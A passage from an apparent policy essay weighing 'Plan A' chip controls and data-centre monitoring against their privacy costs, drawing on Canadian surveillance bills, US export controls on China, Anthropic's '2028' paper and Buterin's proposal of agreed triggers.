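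The bill is not yet law. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses in December, including the law professor Michael Geist, who published his testimony in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

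A separate bill, C-22, covers police and intelligence access to data and is much closer to passing. It would make service providers retain metadata, which shows things like who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*, reports that a Senate committee rejected an amendment that would have limited this duty to data the providers already collect. But the committee added a requirement that measures be "necessary and proportionate", over the objections of police witnesses.

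The full Senate passed the bill 58 to 6 on December 3 and sent it back to the House of Commons. Senators had first voted down, 49 to 13, a clause that would have stopped the government from using one part of the bill to make providers decrypt information or weaken their encryption. In *I Obviously Believe It Can*, Geist (2026) says the bill's backers gave inconsistent reasons for opposing the safeguard, calling it both unnecessary and harmful to police access.

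None of this involves chips, so it supports the claim that states will expand their access to private records with or without Plan A. It also supports the critics' prediction that politicians would drop Plan A's privacy rules, since the senators gave up a safeguard that would have denied the police some access.

### Denying chips to repressive states

Some supporters argue that chip controls protect privacy, at least abroad. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies, including the camera maker Hikvision, over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. When the department introduced the first AI chip controls three years later, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, said that China was using its computing power to track and surveil its citizens.

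Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that powerful AI could remove a limit on authoritarian governments, which have always depended on people to do their watching and punishing. The paper says China already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and sells such technology to other autocrats. It recommends that Washington tighten the chip controls so that American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028.

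There is fairly good evidence that the controls slow Chinese AI developers. Anthropic cites Chinese executives who say the chip shortage is one of their main constraints, and an analysis that puts the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Anthropic admits that Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying the outputs of American models. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since made renting harder. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in keeping chips from them.

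But slowing an AI laboratory doesn't necessarily reduce surveillance, and the paper gives no evidence that the police in Xinjiang or anywhere else have watched fewer people because of the controls. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023. Revenue is a crude measure of surveillance, because Hikvision also sells cameras to shops and factories, but the American restrictions clearly didn't severely damage the company. New York Times reporters found in 2020 that a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, was processing surveillance footage with Intel and Nvidia chips. Those chips were years older and much slower than the H100.

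Reading messages takes little hardware too. Suppose that 1.4 billion people each send 50 messages a day, of 50 tokens each. A small model with eight billion parameters needs about two calculations per parameter for every token, or 5.6 × 10^22 calculations a day for all the messages. About 1,600 H100s could do this at 40 per cent of their full speed. A model 25 times as large would need about 40,000, which is 6 per cent of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

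Chip controls can't stop a government from sorting its citizens' messages. They might do more against AI agents that investigate people individually, because these would need better models and far more computing power per person. Even then, the controls would only delay this kind of surveillance. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, China gets AI in 2029 or 2030 with abilities similar to those of the best American models of 2028.

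Plan A might not keep chips from repressive states, since China would still run its own data centres and regulate its own companies under the deal. People at the AI Futures Project hold different views on export controls, and Marsh is "very uncertain" whether they are good or bad. If America were winning the race, China would have more reason to want a deal and America would have less.

### Replies from the critics

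The essay argues that a loss of privacy doesn't become acceptable just because it is likely anyway. It points out that people who work on AI safety wouldn't let the National Security Agency have a superpowerful AI of its own just because the agency was bound to want one. This seems right, although the likelihood of the loss does reduce how much harm the plan adds. If governments had an 80 per cent chance of banning open-weight models without Plan A, the plan's ban would still do harm in the other 20 per cent of cases, where defenders of open models would have won.

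For the same reason, bad practices at AI companies are a poor argument for adding taps to their data centres. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that only Plan A, with its zero data retention, will ever end the monitoring. That is too strong, because private AI services already exist without the plan, and the plan's own limits would leave most computing outside zero retention. Even a company that deletes conversations can scan them as they arrive.

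Critics also say that it is harder for a state to get a company's records than to use a tap it operates itself. The Canadian Press reported in October that OpenAI was challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooting. The example is odd because the commissioner is investigating to protect privacy, but it shows that a company can make officials defend a demand for records.

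However, a company protects its users only when it wants to. OpenAI's looser criteria mean it will send the police more conversations that no officer requested and no judge reviewed. The critics are right about demands for records, but a company differs less from a tap when it volunteers those records.

One commenter warned that any plan to spread power, except Plan S, has a close variant that concentrates it. An alert public could in theory insist on the better version, but the commenter is very pessimistic about that while American voters choose "the least worst guy". Kokotajlo agrees that advanced AI tends to concentrate power.

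The objection is a good reason to distrust promises that nobody can enforce, but it applies equally to every constitution, since a president could ignore the courts. Most presidents of established democracies don't, partly because judges, legislators and rival parties would lose by it and can resist. The race also has a worse version, in which the winning company or its government keeps everything. It is more useful to ask how many powerful people would lose if someone switched to the worse version. If Washington or Beijing dropped Plan A's privacy rules, the other would lose hardly anything.

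### Buterin on the two forecasts

If superintelligence isn't coming soon, Plan A would create these risks for very little benefit. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin is struck by how far the planners and their critics differ on whether it is. He notes that every scenario in *AI 2040* has superintelligence by 2040 unless people make an enormous effort to prevent it. He says the critics call the plan naive about human cooperation but don't think it naive to assume that superintelligence will go well by default. They also don't seem to him to worry that superintelligence would itself concentrate power. He thinks their position makes sense only if AI is a normal technology.

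The observation fits Ramez Naam better than it fits the essay's author. The author accepts the planners' forecast and still objects to the plan, so agreeing on the forecast would not end the argument.

Buterin doesn't know which forecast is right, so he suggests that the two sides agree on triggers in advance, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them occurred within a set time, everyone would become more open to a slowdown. Each side could accept the bargain because each expects its own forecast to be right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, because people have crossed many supposed red lines in AI with almost no hesitation.

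Waiting would also make chip controls harder to introduce. Marsh points out that each year of delay leaves more chips to find and gives China more time to build its own supply chain. As a compromise, governments could begin with a register of large chip owners, which would reveal almost nothing about users, and develop the monitoring equipment without installing it. They would then need a new decision, and perhaps one of Buterin's triggers, before monitoring any data centre.

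### Facts and values

Several of the open questions are factual, including how fast AI will improve, how many companies would lead the field under each plan, and whether a government would keep its promise of zero retention. People may learn the answer to the last one too late. Bill C-34 could settle a smaller question by showing how often chatbot companies go to the police.

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind thinks that people's reactions depend less on their forecasts than on whether they most fear AI, companies or governments gaining too much power. Mowshowitz replies that reactions should depend mostly on whether someone expects superintelligence. Both can be right, since people who agree about what is likely can still disagree about which outcome would be worst.

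People may disagree about chip controls because they differ on how likely early superintelligence is or on how bad permanent mass surveillance would be. Suppose the controls would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points if superintelligence came soon, and by nothing otherwise, but would raise the risk of permanent mass surveillance by three points in either case. Someone who thinks such surveillance would be half as bad as the catastrophe should favour the controls if the chance of early superintelligence is above 15 per cent. The threshold rises to 30 per cent for someone who thinks the two equally bad, and to 60 per cent for someone who thinks surveillance twice as bad.

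The ten points, the three points and the chance of early superintelligence are matters of fact, though hard to estimate, while how bad surveillance would be compared with the catastrophe is a matter of values. Kokotajlo's argument is about the three points. He believes that Plan A would make surveillance less likely than a race would, and if he is right, even people who fear surveillance most should prefer Plan A to the race.

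Export controls also require a value judgement about whose privacy matters. If the controls work as Anthropic hopes, most of the people they protect live in China and other autocracies, while the taps and records in Plan A would also affect Americans.
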